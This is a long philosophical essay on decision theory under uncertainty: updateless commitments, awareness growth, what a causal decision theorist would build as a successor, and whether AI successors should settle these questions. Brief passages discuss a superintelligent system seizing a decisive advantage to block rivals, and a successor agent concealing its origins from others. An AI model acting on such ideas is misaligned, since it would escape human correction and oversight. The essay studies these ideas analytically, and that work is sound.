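Demski considers an agent that is unsure of its own prior. Suppose people know exactly what they value and are about to give a very capable AI system a prior to act on. They have narrowed the choice to two priors and can't tell which one represents their beliefs, but the system will be able to. They would presumably want it to find out, especially if acting on an even mixture of the two would be disastrous according to the right one. Demski thinks people are in a similar position because they are still working out which prior they endorse, and that they should therefore revise their prior as they learn more about which one that is, rather than freeze the one they have.

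One reader replied that an updateless agent doesn't need to revise its prior to do this, because "find out, then act on the answer" is already the best policy under the mixed prior. Demski responded with an example in which a system thinks it equally likely that people ultimately value puppies or rainbows, and will find out which. Filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. The wrong choice is worth nothing.

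| Policy | Each hypothesis values only what happens if it is true | Each hypothesis also values what happens if the other is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |

In the first column of figures, the best policy is to learn what people value and then act on the answer, which supports the reader's view. In the second, rainbows are valuable under the rainbow hypothesis even in a world where people value puppies, and puppies are valuable under the puppy hypothesis even where people value rainbows. The best policy is then to make rainbows regardless, even after the system discovers that people want puppies. Demski calls such hypotheses nosy neighbours and thinks it is hard to keep them out of a broad prior.

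The reader wasn't sure that such hypotheses make sense. Demski replied that a broad prior contains plenty of nonsense, which is part of his point. But for an agent unsure of its values, nosy hypotheses may make sense. Someone who thinks foreign lives count equally will usually think they would count equally even if the best available arguments pointed the other way. If the foundation's director treated her moral views like this and were strictly updateless, she might study ethics for years and then do what she would have done without studying.

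A defender of strict updatelessness can object that an agent that revises its prior will have a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't. In 2024, Demski answered that nobody, as far as he knew, had proved that an updateless agent would choose to stay updateless either, and that one with a broad prior would probably modify itself out of ignorance. Researchers say that an agent's properties "tile" if it preserves them over time. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic tiling results for several versions of updateless decision theory. These results weaken Demski's answer, but only for agents that meet their conditions. He thought such results might require an agent's choice of what its later self will do to have the same correlations with other agents' choices as the later self's own choice would have. A reader doubted that this holds in practice.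 A person who programs an AI system today probably makes decisions more like other people's, while the system's own decisions, centuries later, may resemble those of other advanced systems.

### When the agent's standards change

Alice revises her policy because she has thought of a new kind of opponent. She might instead discover that her whole method of setting priors was mistaken. Macé and colleagues would like to extend open-mindedness to this case, but they do not settle whether an agent should also be open-minded about its values.

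A more ambitious proposal, "really open-minded updatelessness", covers any change in an agent's philosophical standards that a wiser version of itself would endorse. The agent commits to doing whatever a maximally wise version of itself would have wanted at the start, but this wiser self is hard to specify. Suppose an AI system defines it as a version that reasons perfectly but keeps "my current hypotheses, my principles for setting priors and my view of what exists". If the system later rejects Bayesian epistemology and stops thinking in terms of priors, its commitment still requires it to calculate what follows from the right prior, so it has accidentally locked itself into Bayesianism.

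The system could avoid this by leaving "wise" undefined, but its commitment would then give it no guidance. To define the word well, it would need to know what makes philosophical reflection go well, which is the subject of metaphilosophy. It can't simply adopt whatever views it eventually reaches, because it might reach them through error or another agent's manipulation.

Doubt about decision theory is also a problem, because a commitment to follow the policy one should have chosen at the start assumes that policies should be judged from that starting point. This assumption is part of updatelessness but is disputed in other theories. Suppose Alice commits after the predictor has made its prediction, and her wiser self turns out to be a causal decision theorist. That wiser self would have told her to stay free to swerve. A predictor that expects her to reach this conclusion will dare. So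 the more of her standards she is willing to revise, the less her commitment may deter others.

### What probability a new possibility deserves

Open-minded Alice also needs a way to set a prior over possibilities she has only just thought of. The best-known proposal is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø put forward in 2013. It says that when an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, it should keep the ratios between its credences in the old ones. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew gives the example of an agent that is unsure about the politics of a friend, Jan. The agent's credences are 3/12 that Jan is a liberal, 2/12 that she is a centrist and 7/12 that she is a conservative. It then acquires the concept of a leftist and gives that possibility 4/16. Under reverse Bayesianism, the other three become 3/16,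 2/16 and 7/16.

The rule doesn't help Alice much, because it doesn't specify how much credence to give the new possibility, and whether she should swerve depends entirely on that credence.

The rule also seems to give wrong answers in some cases. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no plausible restriction of the rule would fix this. In her best-known example, a guest at Bob's flat hears someone singing in the shower. The guest thinks the singer is equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, the only tenant the guest is aware of, and so has the same credence in "it is Bob" as in "it is a tenant". The guest then realises that there might be a second tenant. If the two credences must stay equal, the second tenant gets a credence of zero, which is absurd.

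Pettigrew adds a case that also counts against a more careful version of the rule. An agent with no relevant information assigns a credence of 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. It then learns that there are two kinds of liberal, and reasonably spreads its credence evenly over the four positions. Its credence that Jan is a liberal rises to 1/2, while its credences in centrist and conservative each fall to 1/4, so the original ratios are not preserved.

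Other philosophers have tried to defend or replace the rule. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes that an agent should first work out how its set of possibilities has changed, then extend its credences to the new set. de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that orthodox Bayesianism can handle awareness growth. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, considers an agent that spreads its confidence over several priors and acts on the one it trusts most. A new possibility can change which prior it trusts most, so an agent even slightly unsure of its prior may appear to break the rule. Schipper's agent resembles the people Demski describes, who are still deciding which prior to endorse.

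Pettigrew doubts that there is any strict rule. He considered six arguments for conditionalisation, which all support the same response to new evidence, and found that they support different responses to awareness growth. Some allow the agent to adopt any credences, partly because it can't plan for a specific new idea without already having it. Others require only that its current credences be a weighted average of the ones it might later adopt, which permits very strange plans. For example, an agent could plan to become less confident that Jan is on the left if it thinks of a distinction between socialists and communists, provided it would become more confident after thinking of a distinction on the right. The remaining arguments require the agent to keep its old credences when it divides a possibility into finer ones. The case of the two kinds of liberal suggests that this is too strict.

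He concludes that an agent should defer to its old credences only while it still sees the world through them. It often stops seeing the world that way when it thinks of a new idea and realises that it would have started from different credences if it had had the idea at the outset. It may then set new starting credences and update them on all its evidence. Open-minded Alice does nearly the same, but she doesn't update on the predictor's move.

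But for Pettigrew the agent is free to do this, and several sets of starting credences may be rational. If so, there may be no single prior that Alice should have had. She could reasonably settle on 5 per cent and dare, or on 20 per cent and swerve, and her commitment to follow the policy she should have chosen doesn't determine which.

The choice is even harder when the new idea comes from someone with an interest in her answer. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) studies a principal, such as a buyer drawing up a contract, who may learn from the other party about kinds of supplier she had never considered. Because the other party might have mentioned them strategically, applying reverse Bayesianism to everything she hears could give her beliefs that don't fit that party's incentives. The paper therefore applies the rule only to the kinds she can't rule out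 once she is aware of them. It also requires her to be wary and give some probability to at least some of the new possibilities. Alice could take the same approach to a stranger who tells her that the roads are full of reckless drivers.

### Whether others will rely on a revisable commitment

If Alice can make a revisable commitment that others understand, she may not have to choose between committing early and studying first. When she was 80 per cent confident that her prior for a crazy predictor should be 1/20 rather than 1/5, daring at once was worth −0.8, and studying first was worth −1 if the predictor assumed that she would swerve. She could instead commit now to whichever policy her study will support, and a perfect predictor will foresee which one that is. If the study supports a prior of 1/20, she dares, for an average of −0.5. If it supports 1/5, she swerves, for −1. Her overall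 expected payoff is −0.6, the same as if she studied unobserved.

This requires a predictor that can foresee conclusions Alice hasn't reached yet, whereas an ordinary driver would have to guess. If he has the same payoffs as Alice, he will dare only if he is more than 90 per cent sure that she will back down, because a crash is so much worse for him than swerving. Even a fairly loose commitment should therefore deter most drivers.

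Even a few opponents who mispredict Alice can make her policy a bad one. Macé and colleagues count a predictor as crazy if it dares because it misjudged her, since she will crash whether it is reckless or mistaken. Suppose that one opponent in twenty is reckless by nature. If more than about one in nineteen of the others wrongly expects her to back down, the total share of crazy opponents is above 10 per cent and she should give way to everyone. An open-minded agent is harder to predict than a closed-minded one, because an opponent has to work out what it might think of later and how it will respond, rather than just learn its policy.

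According to Macé and colleagues, one reason an open-minded agent might deliberately become closed-minded is that others may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which makes it a more effective commitment. The agent might also do so because rethinking its policy takes too much computation, or because it fears that staying open-minded will lead it to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse. An agent that already doubts its standards has less reason than most to protect them from change. But it is under the same pressure as any other agent to make its commitments easy to simulate, and if its rivals are becoming closed-minded, it may be tempted to do the same before it has finished thinking.

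## Leaving the philosophy to wiser successors

An agent that can't finish thinking before it has to commit might leave the thinking to someone who will do it better. The foundation's director could spend her evenings finding an excellent successor instead of reading decision theory. Nick Bostrom makes a similar case in *Superintelligence* (2014), under the heading "philosophy with a deadline". He argues that a discovery only makes knowledge arrive earlier, so it is worth no more than having that knowledge sooner. If a philosopher solves Newcomb's problem in 2030, and more capable minds would have solved it in 2060, she has given the world thirty years' use of the answer. Bostrom suggests that philosophers postpone some of the eternal questions and work on making it more likely that humanity will have competent successors.

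Leaving the philosophy to wiser successors is good advice if nobody needs the answer in the meantime and if the successors will find it whatever standards they start from. Eli Tyre raised the second condition when he asked why the early Singularity Institute, a research group later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked so much on decision theory. The institute expected someone to build a "seed AI", a system that would improve itself until it was far more intelligent than people. Most of its original parts would be flawed, and it would find and replace them. Tyre wondered why it would not also notice that its decision theory let others exploit it, and replace that too.

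One answer in the discussion was that self-improvement in decision theory can lead to several different theories. Rob Bensinger gave another reason for the research. He thinks it would be fine for correct reasoning to arise incidentally in an AI system, as long as it does arise and the system is safe. But CDT and EDT both recommend such strange behaviour in some cases that he suspects people have misunderstood something basic about how decisions work.

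### What a causal decision theorist would build

A causal decision theorist that can rewrite itself will adopt a different theory. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that it is uncontroversial that someone who can bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction is made should do so. Philosophers call a decision theory self-recommending if it recommends itself when an agent asks which theory to use. SMK, in *All of SMK's Comments + Replies*, traces this notion to work by Brian Skyrms in 1982. Causal decision theory (CDT) is not self-recommending in a world with predictors. The procedure that a causal decision theorist would build into its successor is called son-of-CDT, and it differs from both CDT and updatelessness.

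Suppose a causal decision theorist rewrites itself on Monday and expects to play Newcomb's game later that week against two predictors, each right 99 per cent of the time. The first examined it on Sunday and has already filled its box or left it empty. The second will examine it on Tuesday. Monday's rewriting will affect what the second predictor finds, so the agent expects a successor that takes one box to do far better against that predictor than one that takes both. Since the rewriting can't affect the first prediction, the agent reasons that taking both boxes there will leave its successor $1,000 richer. It therefore builds a successor that takes one box against the second predictor and both against the first, even though the first very probably foresaw this and left its box empty.

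An evidential decision theorist would instead build a successor that takes one box in both games, because building it is good news about Sunday's prediction as well as Tuesday's. But if it already knows that Omega's coin has landed tails, it has no reason to build a successor that will pay.

| Situation | Successor built by CDT on Monday | Successor built by EDT on Monday | Agent that was updateless from the start |
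| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb's predictor examined the agent on Sunday | Takes both boxes | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| Newcomb's predictor examines the successor on Tuesday | Takes one box | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| Omega's coin landed tails on Sunday, and the agent knows it | Refuses to pay | Refuses to pay | Pays |
| Omega examines the successor and tosses the coin on Tuesday | Pays | Pays | Pays |

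The dates stand in for causal influence. If a predictor is so far away that no signal from Monday's rewriting can reach it before it predicts, son-of-CDT will treat it like Sunday's predictor, even if it predicts on Tuesday. So son-of-CDT will cooperate with a twin if its own design causally influences the twin's choice, but not with a twin in a distant galaxy.

This could matter a great deal to an agent that takes the Evidentialist's Wager seriously. In Moral Newcomb, with 99 distant counterparts and a prediction that has already been made, an agent with 10 per cent credence in EDT should hedge by taking one box. If it builds a successor that follows CDT because it finds CDT most likely, the successor will take both boxes. However intelligent the successor is, it won't regard this as a fault, so it will never restore the hedge.

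### The demand for $9.99

Yudkowsky argues that son-of-CDT would also do badly in negotiations. His example is the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or gets nothing for either of them by rejecting. Suppose the first player is a causal decision theorist and the second follows logical decision theory (LDT), a family of theories that includes functional decision theory. An LDT agent chooses as though it were deciding the result of its reasoning wherever anyone runs or predicts that reasoning. This one can predict the first player, and its policy is to reject any offer below $9.99. The causal decision theorist takes that policy as given, so it offers $9.99 and keeps a cent.

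In 2018 Michael Cohen told Yudkowsky he doubted that decision theory mattered much for AI safety. Cohen was more than 99 per cent confident that a superintelligent causal decision theorist with the right goals would secure a good future. He accepted that it would soon turn itself into a different kind of agent, and said he would trust the result. He suggested that it could make itself unexploitable before any dangerous adversary existed.

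Yudkowsky argued that a causal decision theorist's successors inherit its weakness. Suppose it considers building a stubborn successor that will never offer an LDT agent more than $5. It predicts that the LDT agent will keep refusing such offers anyway, so a stubborn successor would get nothing and a compliant one would get a cent. It therefore builds the compliant one. The LDT agent has simulated this reasoning and knows that refusing will work. A parent that followed LDT would recognise that the other side had simulated its reasoning, and would build the stubborn successor. According to Yudkowsky, the causal decision theorist sees no such connection between its own reasoning and the LDT agent's policy.

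Cohen replied that the LDT agent would need some way to tell which agents to exploit. It can't exploit every agent created after the first causal decision theorist, because some humans have been causal decision theorists, so that would now include everyone. He asked whether other LDT agents would offer only a cent to an LDT agent built by a human with a causal decision theorist among her ancestors. Yudkowsky answered that son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm, which causal decision theorists would all tend to build. Cohen was not convinced. He thought son-of-CDT could be almost anything, because what a causal decision theorist builds depends on the adversaries it expects, and if LDT agents treat any kind of newcomer fairly, it will build that kind.

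Linda Linsefors added that the LDT agent can exploit the successor only if it knows the successor's history. A successor that could hide its origins, or pass for an agent that had always followed LDT, might avoid this.

These replies limit the damage, and a small calculation shows by how much. Let q be the parent's probability that the LDT agent would accept $5 from a stubborn successor, perhaps because it can't tell who built it. A stubborn successor is then worth 5q dollars. A compliant one is worth whatever the LDT agent leaves it, so the LDT agent can demand up to

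10 − 5q

dollars before the parent prefers to build a stubborn successor. If q is 0.2 per cent, the LDT agent can demand $9.99, as in Yudkowsky's example. If q is 10 per cent it can demand $9.50, and if q is 40 per cent, $8. Uncertainty about ancestry helps, but the parent has to be quite confident of it before its successor gets anything like a fair share.

Cohen's other objection avoids the question of ancestry. He argued that if the causal decision theorist is the first system of its kind, it will gain a decisive advantage and make sure that nothing able to challenge it is ever built. It would have to do this anyway to count as a success, he thought, and a better decision theory would then bring no further benefit. He admitted that relying on this objection would concede a good deal of Yudkowsky's argument. The objection also leaves out distant civilisations, which the system could not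 prevent from arising, and any gains from cooperating with them.

Yudkowsky allowed that a causal decision theorist might be safe to use for a limited task. It would have to think only about matters close to it in space, time and probability, fall short of superintelligence across all domains, and be unable to modify itself freely. He thought its designers should still study LDT, to learn which kinds of thinking to restrict. He compared them to programmers choosing between two methods of sorting a list, and said he would trust a programmer's choice of the simpler method more if the programmer understood the harder one.

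### Whether better reasoners would agree

If all sufficiently intelligent agents would end up with the same decision theory, people could leave the subject to their successors and expect much the same answer from any of them. One participant in the discussion of Tyre's question thought decision theory was more like values than like empirical beliefs. Very intelligent agents can have different values, and the participant saw no reason to expect them to share a decision theory either, since CDT and EDT agents would modify themselves into different kinds of agent. He or she suspected that priors, or at least the choice of a universal prior, might be subjective in the same way. A universal prior spreads credence over every hypothesis a computer could express and favours the simpler ones.

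Another participant found this very hard to believe, and asked whether greater intelligence reliably leads agents to cooperate with copies of themselves. It does in many cases. A causal decision theorist that foresees a Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin will rewrite itself to cooperate, provided the twin's choice will depend on the rewriting. The participant accepted that decision theories don't fully converge, but replied that beliefs don't either. Bayesians with different priors converge only if they gave probability zero to the same things, yet nobody concludes that beliefs are just a matter of taste. The participant suggested that decision theories might also fall into classes, with all the minds anyone will actually build in the same class, but wasn't confident of this and thought hardly anyone had studied it.

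The comparison with beliefs is weakest when it comes to the role of evidence. Suppose a successor runs a million simulated Newcomb games to find out which decision theory is right. The one-boxers will end up far richer, but evidential and causal decision theorists both expected that and already disagree about what it proves, so running more games wouldn't help.

Priors also resemble values in a more technical way. In an online exchange, *The fact that priors and utility functions can be transformed*, one participant pointed out that, in the usual framework, a change in an agent's beliefs can be offset by a change in its preferences. Suppose one director gives the disease a 50 per cent chance and counts every life at home as 1. Another gives it a 25 per cent chance, but counts each of those lives as 2 if there is an outbreak and as two thirds if there isn't. Both value the clinics at 5,000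 and the vaccine at 4,000, and they will agree about every other gift. No one can tell from their choices whether they differ in their priors or only in their values. So if intelligent agents needn't share values, it is hard to show from their choices alone that they must share priors. One could also argue in the other direction, from an objectively correct prior to objectively better goals, but another participant in the exchange rejected that step.

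Agreement among people who think a lot about decision theory isn't strong evidence of convergence. *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform* questions a claim that basically everyone who has thought hard about the subject agrees that an agent controls the policy of all agents sufficiently like it. Many people, including DiGiovanni, feel they should cooperate with an exact copy of themselves, but evidential decision theory can justify this without assuming that an agent is an algorithm spread over many bodies. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) finds that decades of debate between evidential and causal decision theory have produced no consensus among philosophers, and proposes restating the subject in the structural equations that statisticians use to describe causes. This might make the dispute clearer, though both sides could accept the same equations and still disagree about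 which probability an agent should act on.

DiGiovanni thinks nobody can be confident that advanced AI systems will converge on a right answer, especially before they have to make high-stakes decisions. People may therefore need "decision theory alignment", which means making sure that a system's decision theory serves their goals.

The participant who compared decision theory to values suggested a less demanding approach, building AI systems that are "decision-theoretically corrigible". In AI safety, a corrigible system lets people correct it. These systems would try to avoid actions that rely on a decision theory people might reject on reflection, and would help people work out what they think. The participant had no opinion on whether this was more promising for decision theories than for values. The approach seems workable when there is a neutral option, such as holding the money for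 another year. But Newcomb's problem allows only two acts, and each relies on a theory that some thoughtful people reject. A corrigible system would have to ask people which act to choose, so they would still face the question they had hoped to leave to it.

### Handing over a method

People might instead give their successors a good way of doing philosophy and let them work out the decision theory. Yudkowsky argued against this in 2012. He thought a machine could in principle answer a philosophical question that its makers couldn't, but that they were very unlikely to be able to know in advance that its answer would be right. In his view, philosophical problems are hard because nobody knows what procedure would produce the answer, not because they need more calculation than a human mind can manage. Anyone who did know the procedure could probably carry it out with little computing power.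 He asked readers to imagine someone who claimed to have written a program that would solve the problem of free will after a thousand years of computing time.

Dai took the opposite view in 2019. He compared decision theory to factoring a large number, where it is much easier to look for a method of factoring than to factor the number directly. His main hope is that sound metaphilosophy might have a wider "basin of attraction" than sound decision theory, meaning that repeated correction would lead to it from a wider range of starting points. An agent that begins with CDT will judge every proposed repair by CDT and end up with son-of-CDT, but an agent whose way of doing philosophy is somewhat faulty, perhaps because it is too easily impressed by elegant arguments, might notice the fault and correct it.

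Dai's evidence is that people clearly don't already use a decision theory that would lead them to the correct one, but plausibly do philosophy in a way that would lead them to the correct way of doing it. This is hard to assess, because knowing that people are inside the basin requires knowing where it leads. The claim is also in some tension with Dai's own view that most of what people have called philosophy was not careful reasoning, although if the basin is wide, even quite careless reasoners might be inside it.

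One reader asked how people could trust an AI system to remove the flaws in its decision theory if they couldn't check whether it had any. The reader imagined a system that others could exploit at first but that would repair itself within a hundred years, which would be fine if nobody exploited it before then. Dai replied that people have no formal definition of a flaw in a decision theory, and that any definition they wrote might be flawed too. They could search for a very long time without being sure they had found every flaw. He thought this mattered less for metaphilosophy, because inside a wide basin the remaining flaws should eventually be found.

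Designers could give a machine a method for doing philosophy in at least two ways. In what Dai calls the black-box approach, the machine consults human philosophers, or detailed models of them, without the designers understanding how those philosophers reason. In the white-box approach, the designers understand philosophical reasoning well enough to write it as an algorithm. Yudkowsky's objection applies fully to the white-box approach. The black-box approach avoids it because the designers don't need to know the procedure, but the machine inherits any flaws the philosophers have. Designers with a partial understanding could combine the two approaches.

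Another reader thought this was circular, because people would need a safe AI system to solve the problem and would need the solution to make the system safe. Dai answered that he could see no feasible alternative. He would like the world to agree not to build such systems until people had studied every aspect of their safety, but he didn't expect it to. If superintelligent systems did everything except philosophy, philosophical progress would fall behind other progress, which he thought would be disastrous. *The argument from philosophical difficulty* (Dai, 2019) considers several ways humanity might handle its unsolved philosophical problems, none of them easy. For example, people might learn a vast amount of philosophy before developing the technology further, or they might solve metaphilosophy and program it into an AI system.

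### Questions that no test can settle

Even a loyal and very capable successor may lack the judgement people were counting on. One writer on AI safety illustrates this with two copies of an imaginary system called AlignedBot, which is as good as possible at every task with objective feedback. The copies are considering acausal trade, in which agents that can't affect or contact each other each do something the other wants, because each expects the other to reason as it does. One copy has a credence of 0.213 that certain distant minds decide as it does. The other asks why it trusts the principles behind that figure. The first replies that they have worked, and the second objects that the principles define what counts as working. They consider asking more copies of themselves, but they are already doing that. They then decide to look up their developers' views and idealise them, but realise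 they don't know what "idealise" means.

The writer uses "wisdom concepts" to mean ideas that help define what a catastrophic mistake would be, but for which no clear objective check can show that one view is more correct than another. These include metaphilosophy, decision theory, what makes a prior rational, what exists at the most basic level, and how an agent should allow for possibilities it has never thought of.

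People can't leave all of these questions to their successors, because the first successors will need some attitude towards them from the start, and that attitude will shape the next generation's. For example, if the developers had trained AlignedBot to treat every belief as a precise probability, its copies might argue for years about whether a probability should be 0.213 or 0.214 without ever asking whether a precise figure was justified. Nobody can check for the right attitudes by watching how a system behaves on other tasks. A system could do excellent engineering and have no wish to disempower people, and still not approach these questions as its makers would on reflection. The writer leaves open how much of this work people need to do in advance.

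Agreement on a decision theory would still leave some questions open. Two followers of EDT may disagree about what it means to decide to cooperate with distant agents. One may think it means committing to cooperate with everyone who makes the same commitment, and the other that it means doing something cooperative today. A successor may also find that objective Bayesianism supports one act and subjective Bayesianism another. It then needs some credence in each view of how to set credences, but using either view to choose that credence would beg the question.

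Leaving the questions to a large number of human minds, perhaps running as software, would avoid some of these difficulties. But the choice of people may depend on accidents of history or on who is in power, and nobody can easily show afterwards that they were the wrong people. Competition could also favour philosophical views for reasons unrelated to their merit. The foundation's director has the same problem on a small scale, because if she picks the candidate whose views on foreign aid seem wisest to her, she has partly answered the question she meant to leave to him.

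Even if an AI successor really is wiser, with better intuitions than ours about a new question, it might be unable to pass on more than its conclusion. *Tentatively against making AIs wise* points out that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, contains a network that can indicate which moves look best but can't explain why. People also find it easier to report an intuition than to account for it, and the reasons they give may be ones they thought of afterwards. In Go, people can at least see who wins, but if the successor advised the director to count foreign lives at half, she could accept or ignore the advice without any way to find out whether it was right.

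### How language models answer

Language models offer a little evidence about what artificial successors might think. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of capability and attitude questions about Newcomb-like problems. Decision theorists agree on the answers to the capability questions, which are usually about what a given theory recommends, but disagree on the attitude questions. Models differed considerably in their attitudes, but those that did better on the capability questions tended to favour EDT.

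This result might be an early sign of convergence, or it might reflect a shared bias, since developers train their models on much of the same human writing and by similar methods. Some of that writing comes from online communities that favour one-boxing. The result also conflicts with the majority view among philosophers, who are capable of understanding the questions. And a model's answer to a question about Newcomb's problem may not predict what it would do when facing the problem.

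*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can induce language models to cooperate with each other. One of its measures of similarity is how often two models give the same answers to a set of Newcomb-like questions, which again includes both attitude and capability questions. One attitude question is about two exact copies playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, where one chooses first but the other doesn't see the choice. One capability question is whether Alice, who is about to face a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, should buy and wear a sleep mask.

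A model can correctly answer the mask question under each decision theory without having a view about which theory Alice ought to follow. If she follows EDT and can see the money, her choice gives her no new evidence about what the boxes contain, so she will take both. A predictor that foresees this will leave the large box empty. If she can't see the money, she will take only the large box, and the predictor will probably have filled it, so she should wear the mask. If she follows CDT, she will take both boxes with or without the mask, so it is a waste of money.

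Two models that answer at random would agree on about 34 per cent of the questions. Agreement above that could come from shared attitudes or just from shared competence. If half the questions tested capabilities and half tested attitudes, two models that got every capability question right and disagreed on every attitude question would still agree 50 per cent of the time. Nobody can mark the answers to the attitude questions right or wrong, but they matter more to anyone who hopes to leave decision theory to such systems.

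## How much further philosophical work is worth

MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone facing Moral Newcomb, where 8.8 lives are at stake according to EDT and 1 according to CDT. She learns that a time machine has delivered a book from the year 10,000, which she can buy for $5. According to the blurb, humanity has discovered the correct decision theory after long reflection, and the arguments are so clear that anyone can follow them and everyone will accept them. The book also applies the theory to her choice.

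### Why neither theory recommends the book

The best plan is to take one box according to EDT and both boxes according to CDT. On either theory, paying $5 for the book first only makes the best plan $5 worse. MacAskill and colleagues exclude other reasons for wanting the book. The agent doesn't value the truth about rationality for its own sake, won't become famous by explaining it to others, and will forget what she has read once she has chosen. So if she ought simply to do what the correct decision theory recommends, she ought to keep her $5, whichever theory is correct.

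They find this deeply counterintuitive, because saving such a trivial sum seems reckless when lives are at stake. As in Almost Equal Amounts and Empty Box, they conclude that what she ought to do depends in some sense on her credences in the two theories. This is weaker than the claim that she ought to hedge, but they think anyone who accepts it should plausibly accept hedging too. They reason that most resistance to hedging in moral philosophy comes from doubts about a common scale, and that those doubts matter less here.

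A critic could reply that, on each theory, the agent should skip the book only if she will take the right boxes without it. Suppose she will take both boxes unless she reads it. If EDT is correct, the book will change her mind, so she should buy it even according to EDT. But if CDT is correct, the book will only confirm her choice, and she should keep her money. She still has to consider how likely each theory is before deciding whether to buy it, so the reply doesn't seem to defeat the argument.

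In *The Value of Normative Information*, Russell (2021) considers an argument for hedging based on the principle that learning truths about what one ought to do has practical value. But Russell also finds that this principle is inconsistent with the more familiar principle that learning facts about the world has practical value. An agent that always sees practical value in learning what it ought to do must therefore accept that it would sometimes do better not to learn an ordinary fact.

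### What a settled answer is worth

MacAskill and colleagues don't calculate what the book is worth, but their figures are enough to do so. Suppose an agent that hedges has credence p in one theory, which has a at stake in the choice. It has credence 1 − p in a rival theory, which favours the opposite choice and has b at stake. If pa is larger than (1 − p)b, the agent already follows the first theory. The book will change its choice only if the rival is correct, and it will then gain b, so the book is worth (1 − p)b. If (1 − p)b is larger, the same reasoning gives pa. Knowing which theory is correct is therefore worth

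min{pa, (1 − p)b}

This is highest when the two amounts are equal, which happens when p is b/(a + b). The book is then worth

ab/(a + b)

which is always less than the smaller of the two stakes.

In Moral Newcomb, an agent with 30 per cent credence in EDT will take one box without reading the book. The book can help only by revealing that CDT is correct, so it is worth 0.7 of a life. Its value peaks at about 0.9 of a life, for an agent with 10.2 per cent credence in EDT, who is indifferent between taking one box and taking both. The $5 price is very low by comparison. If it costs $1,500 to save a life, a figure MacAskill uses in his thesis, $5 would save one three-hundredth of a life. An agent should refuse the book only if its credence in EDT is below about one in 2,600 or its credence in CDT is below about one in 300.

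| Choice | At stake for EDT | At stake for CDT | Most that a settled answer can be worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral Newcomb | 8.8 lives | 1 life | 0.90 lives |
| Moral Newcomb with 99 fully correlated counterparts | 880 lives | 1 life | just under 1 life |
| High-Stakes Predictor I | about a million lives | a stick of gum | just under a stick of gum |
| The director's choice between clinics and vaccine | 3,000 lives | 1,000 lives | 750 lives |

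By the formula, an answer is worth very little to an agent with 99 counterparts because a huge stake under only one theory isn't enough to make further philosophical work valuable. In High-Stakes Predictor I, an agent that takes EDT at all seriously will leave the gum anyway, and one that doesn't is almost certain that the book's answer won't be to leave it. The foundation's director has much more to gain from an answer because her choice has high stakes under both theories.

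An agent that doesn't hedge would gain more from the book. Suppose it has 30 per cent credence in EDT, has 99 counterparts, and always follows the theory it finds most likely. It will take both boxes unless it learns that EDT is correct. On the same scale, the book is worth 0.3 × 880, or 264 lives, to this agent, compared with 0.7 lives to an agent that hedges. Hedging is therefore a partial substitute for further philosophical work.

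Stipulating that the reader forgets the book also keeps its value low. If a thousand people each faced Moral Newcomb with 30 per cent credence in EDT and shared one copy, the book would be worth 700 lives. Published research is more like the shared copy, because many people can use its answers repeatedly.

### A foundation and a career

MacAskill applies similar reasoning to moral questions in his thesis. In his first example, the head of a foundation can spend $2.25 billion on preventing 1.5 million deaths from malaria, or on a campaign that will spare a billion chickens from factory farms. She is 99 per cent sure that helping chickens has no value. She gives the other 1 per cent to the view that sparing one chicken is worth a tenth as much as saving a human life. The campaign's expected value is therefore equal to that of saving a million people, so she should fund malaria prevention.

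If she learned that chickens do matter, the campaign would be worth 100 million lives, which is 98.5 million more than the malaria programme. A 1 per cent chance of this gain is worth 985,000 lives. At $1,500 per life, she should be willing to pay almost $1.48 billion to learn for certain whether chickens matter. MacAskill rounds this down to $1.4 billion. He concludes that if her budget is fixed, she should be willing to spend 38 per cent of it to learn how to use the rest. With unrounded figures, the share is 39.6 per cent, or about $890 million.

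MacAskill made up the credences of the head of the foundation, though he tried to keep them reasonable, and he based the costs on information from charity evaluators. The result would hold even if she were far from certain about chickens. If her credence that they matter were 50 per cent, she would choose the campaign, and a certain answer would still be worth 750,000 lives. But the value of an answer depends heavily on how much chickens might matter. If the view she is unsure about valued a chicken at a hundredth of a human life instead of a tenth, the answer would be worth only 85,000 lives. At a thousandth, it would be worth nothing, because she would choose to fight malaria whatever she learned.

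In another example, Sophie, a student from a poor family, has won a scholarship to a top university and is choosing a career. As a charity worker, she would save 100 lives in the developing world. As a lawyer, she would improve the lives of 22 relatives by 30 per cent each, and MacAskill counts each improvement as 0.3 of a life saved. Sophie is 95 per cent confident that a benefit to her family is 100 times as important as the same benefit to strangers, and has 5 per cent credence that the two are equally important.

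On MacAskill's figures, a woman choosing a career should become a lawyer, because law is worth 660 units and charity work is worth 595 on average. If she learned that strangers matter equally, she would switch to charity work and gain 9,340 units. A 5 per cent chance of that gain is worth 467 units. If study were certain to answer the question, she should be willing to study for up to 28.3 years before starting a 40-year career, since a lawyer produces 16.5 units a year. If she had only 40 years for both study and work, she should be willing to spend a little over 16 of them studying.

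These figures depend on an assumption about scale. MacAskill gives a relative's life a value of 100 on both views, so a stranger's life is worth 1 if family matters more and 100 if everyone matters equally. One could instead give a stranger's life a value of 1 on both views, so that a relative's life is worth 100 on the first view and 1 on the second. This would change the figures without changing the facts, Sophie's credences or the relative importance of family and strangers on each view.

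| | A relative's life is worth 100 on both views | A stranger's life is worth 1 on both views |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law, if family matters more | 660 | 660 |
| Charity work, if family matters more | 100 | 100 |
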